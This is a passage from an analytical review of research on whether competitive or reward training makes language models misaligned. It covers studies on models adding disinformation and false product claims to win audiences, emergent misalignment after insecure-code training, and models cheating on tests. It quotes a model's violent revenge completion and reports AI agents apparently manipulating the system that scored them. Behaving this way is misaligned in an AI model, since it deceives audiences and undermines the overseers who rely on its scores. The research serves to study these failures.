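These changes are less dramatic than the figures in the paper's summary, which gives relative increases such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

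If GPT-4o judged one pitch for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, the number of Qwen's pitches with misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The number of its social media posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the number of Llama's posts with disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, a bigger change than most of the rises.

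The ten results together are more convincing than most of them are individually. If each of the ten rates were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would rise only about 1% of the time. The rates aren't fully independent, because GPT-4o checked the same election messages for both populism and disinformation. Still, training probably increased some kinds of harmful content, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

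It is much less clear that rivalry was the cause. The model writes each message from the description of the product, candidate or event, without seeing the competing message. It has no way to respond to a rival, let alone sabotage one. Let v(m) be how much message m appeals to the audience. A simple model of the audience's choice between m and a rival message m′ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v(m)-v(m'))}}$$

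A message is more likely to win if its appeal is higher, whatever the rival message is like. If a false claim adds 1 to the appeal of a pitch that is otherwise as good as its rival, the pitch's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. But the claim would also raise the pitch's score if the audience rated the pitch alone, so training on those ratings would favour the claim too. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. This claim would please a customer who likes silicone, with or without a second pitch.

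A good control would be a model trained on ratings of single messages. If it lied as much as the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, the cause would be the reward for pleasing an audience that can't check the facts. That would be a wider problem than competition, because developers often train chat models on people's approval. The approval in the experiment seems realistic, since people preferred Llama's product descriptions from after training to those from before in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

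The experiment also does not test spillover, because the models were trained and tested on the same three kinds of task. Most of the harm falls on the audience, not on the competitor. This fits the incentive explanation well, since a claim that wins customers is profitable whether or not it is true, but there is no sign of hostility towards rivals.

### Selfish rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues trained language models on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding them for morally good moves as well as for points. The models learned to cooperate, and they also cooperated in other games. An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that this does not prove the models had generalized, because the other games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long.

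Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, built on this work and included a version of the training that rewarded only the game's points. Singh then tested the models on 30 short stories with four choices each. In one, a merchant must decide whether to sell medicine to a poor family at a loss or serve a wealthy customer. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so lower is better.

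| Reward in training | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Points only | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Points and moral actions | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Points and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

Training on points alone barely changed one model, made one slightly worse and made another slightly better. Selfish reward is a poor explanation even for the model that got worse, because both kinds of moral training also raised its score. With only 30 stories, all of these changes could be due to chance. A single research group also rated the stories, so the "selfish" label reflects that group's standards.

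The choice of opponent creates a further problem. The models played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Affonso's study, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round. Over n rounds, the totals are

$$\text{always defect: } n+4 \qquad\qquad \text{always cooperate: } 3n$$

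In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points and always cooperating earns 30, so a selfish player who thinks ahead should cooperate. Rewarding a model only for its points could therefore teach it to cooperate, or to defect if training credits each move only with that round's points. To study the effects of rewarded exploitation, researchers would need an opponent that the model can exploit, such as one that always cooperates. They should also check that the model has learned to exploit it before testing anything else.

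An and Du trained a small model on written moral dilemmas, rewarding choices and reasoning that fit a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism. The model then applied the theory to dilemmas it had not seen. This was a modest generalization, because the new dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same two-option format. But it suggests that reward can teach a language model a principle rather than a list of answers. If a model can learn "do whatever wins" in the same way, a wide variety of contests might teach it better than thousands of rounds of one game.

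### Bad behaviour that spreads

None of these experiments shows harmful behavior spreading from a contest to an unrelated task. Research on emergent misalignment has found such spreading after other kinds of training. Betley and colleagues first reported it in GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

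How often this happens depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original rate was about 20% on eight questions chosen because they had already produced interesting answers. The rate was about 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of extra training, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They then had the models complete 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about making the person beg for their life at gunpoint and then shooting them.

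The code contained nothing about betrayal or revenge, so a language model can produce vengeful text after training that included no rival, defeat or other cause for anger. If a model trained on contests produced such text, that would be weak evidence that losing had made it vengeful. It would also be weak evidence of how the model acts, as the steering experiment with forgiveness showed.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Larger models were more susceptible, although the evidence for a threshold at around 200 billion parameters comes from very few models.

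Where misalignment appeared, it appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models throughout training and looked for the last one without statistically significant misalignment. By then, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Stopping early would therefore avoid most of the misalignment while losing little of the skill, though a copy with no significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned.

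### Character, distance and overtraining

Training on insecure code may lead to violent answers because it brings out a malicious persona, which then answers other questions too. Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that correspond to misaligned personas, and could change its behaviour by adjusting them. The persona explanation also fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code mostly did not cause the problem when the code was requested for teaching.

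Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this explanation makes models too much like people. They argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and that one can predict where it will spread before training begins. They gave each prompt to the original model and recorded the activity in its middle layers as a list of numbers, h. They then compared it with c, the average activity for the training prompts:

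$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The distance d is 0 if h and c point in the same direction, and it grows as they point further apart. After training the models on insecure code or bad advice, Li, Dai and colleagues tested them on 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer in an evil way. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 in the models before this training.

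The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from each model's best-performing layer. For bad medical, financial and sports advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. This doesn't explain the results for insecure code, where closer prompts had no strong tendency to be more open-ended.

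Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. One such change turned bad medical advice into a computer function that returns the same advice. The size of this effect is hard to explain if training simply taught the model that it was malicious.

The persona explanation could still hold if a character can depend on context. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned behaviour came back when the prompt contained cues from training, and a model that is malicious only in familiar settings would produce the same pattern of distances. Li, Dai and colleagues found that models told by a prompt to be evil were evil at any distance, but that prompt was present every time, whereas training may tie a character to certain cues. Their comparison is therefore evidence against a complete switch of character but does not rule out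 a partial one.

Distance also can't explain why the trained model's answers are evil. Requests for secure code and for insecure code can be almost identical, so the two sets of training prompts can lie in nearly the same place, yet only training on the insecure answers leads to threats with a gun. The content of the training answers must therefore matter, and the persona explanation offers a mechanism. Distance seems better for predicting where the misalignment will appear, and overtraining seems better for predicting when it will appear.

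The two newer studies differ on models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, where Li, Dai and colleagues found clear effects and Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent ones. Different training data probably explain part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. The tests also differed, since Li, Dai and colleagues kept only prompts that invite an evil answer.

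Serious harm doesn't require malice or a learned imitation of it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an intrusion into a real company's systems in which the AI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand or manipulate the system that scored them, according to METR's investigation in August 2026.

### What to expect from contests

Most studies of emergent misalignment train models on bad examples, whereas contests use reward. The closest evidence comes from models that learn to cheat on tests, because they discover that an illegitimate method gets a high score. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can lead to broader misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite experiments by Taylor and colleagues in which training on such cheating had a similar effect, though the effect was weak or absent in two small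 Qwen models.

Applied to contests, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If fair play wins | If lying or sabotage wins |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Little reason for harm to spread | Harm spreads widely, because the winning moves suggest a bad character |
| Distance | Little harm to spread | Harm spreads mainly to situations like the contest, such as negotiations and rankings |
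| Overtraining | Little harm to spread | Harm spreads late in training, mostly in large models |

All three explanations predict little trouble from tic-tac-toe, where the best move is never a dishonest one. *Moloch's Bargain* is a harder case because some of its winning messages contained lies. The great majority did not, so the persona explanation predicts at most a weak effect. The distance explanation predicts that any dishonesty would spread first to similar tasks, such as writing a job application or a fundraising letter. The overtraining explanation predicts little spread in models with only 8 billion parameters. El and Zou's models would be easy to test on such tasks, and a clear spread of dishonesty to distant tasks would count against all three explanations.

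Early stopping may be harder to use in self-play than in training on insecure code. A developer can see when a model has learned to write insecure code, because its score on that task levels off. A model that plays against itself wins about half of its decisive games however good it becomes, so the developer can't tell from its win rate when it has finished learning. The developer would have to test it against fixed opponents, as Yuan and colleagues did to measure skill. Even then, there may be no clear point at which the task is finished, because the model has new things to learn as its opponent improves.

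The most informative experiment would separate competition from the harm it rewards, much as Adachi and Willoughby tried to separate competition from violence. Researchers could train copies of a large model on two versions of a zero-sum trading game. In one, players could profit by lying about what their goods are worth to them. In the other, a referee would reveal the true values, so lying would gain nothing. A third copy would play the version with lying, but would be rewarded for its own gains instead of for winning. If harmful behavior spread beyond the game after training on both zero-sum versions but not the third, the rivalry itself would be the likely cause. If it spread only from the two games that rewarded lying, removing the rivalry would not be enough, and developers would have to stop rewarding the lies.
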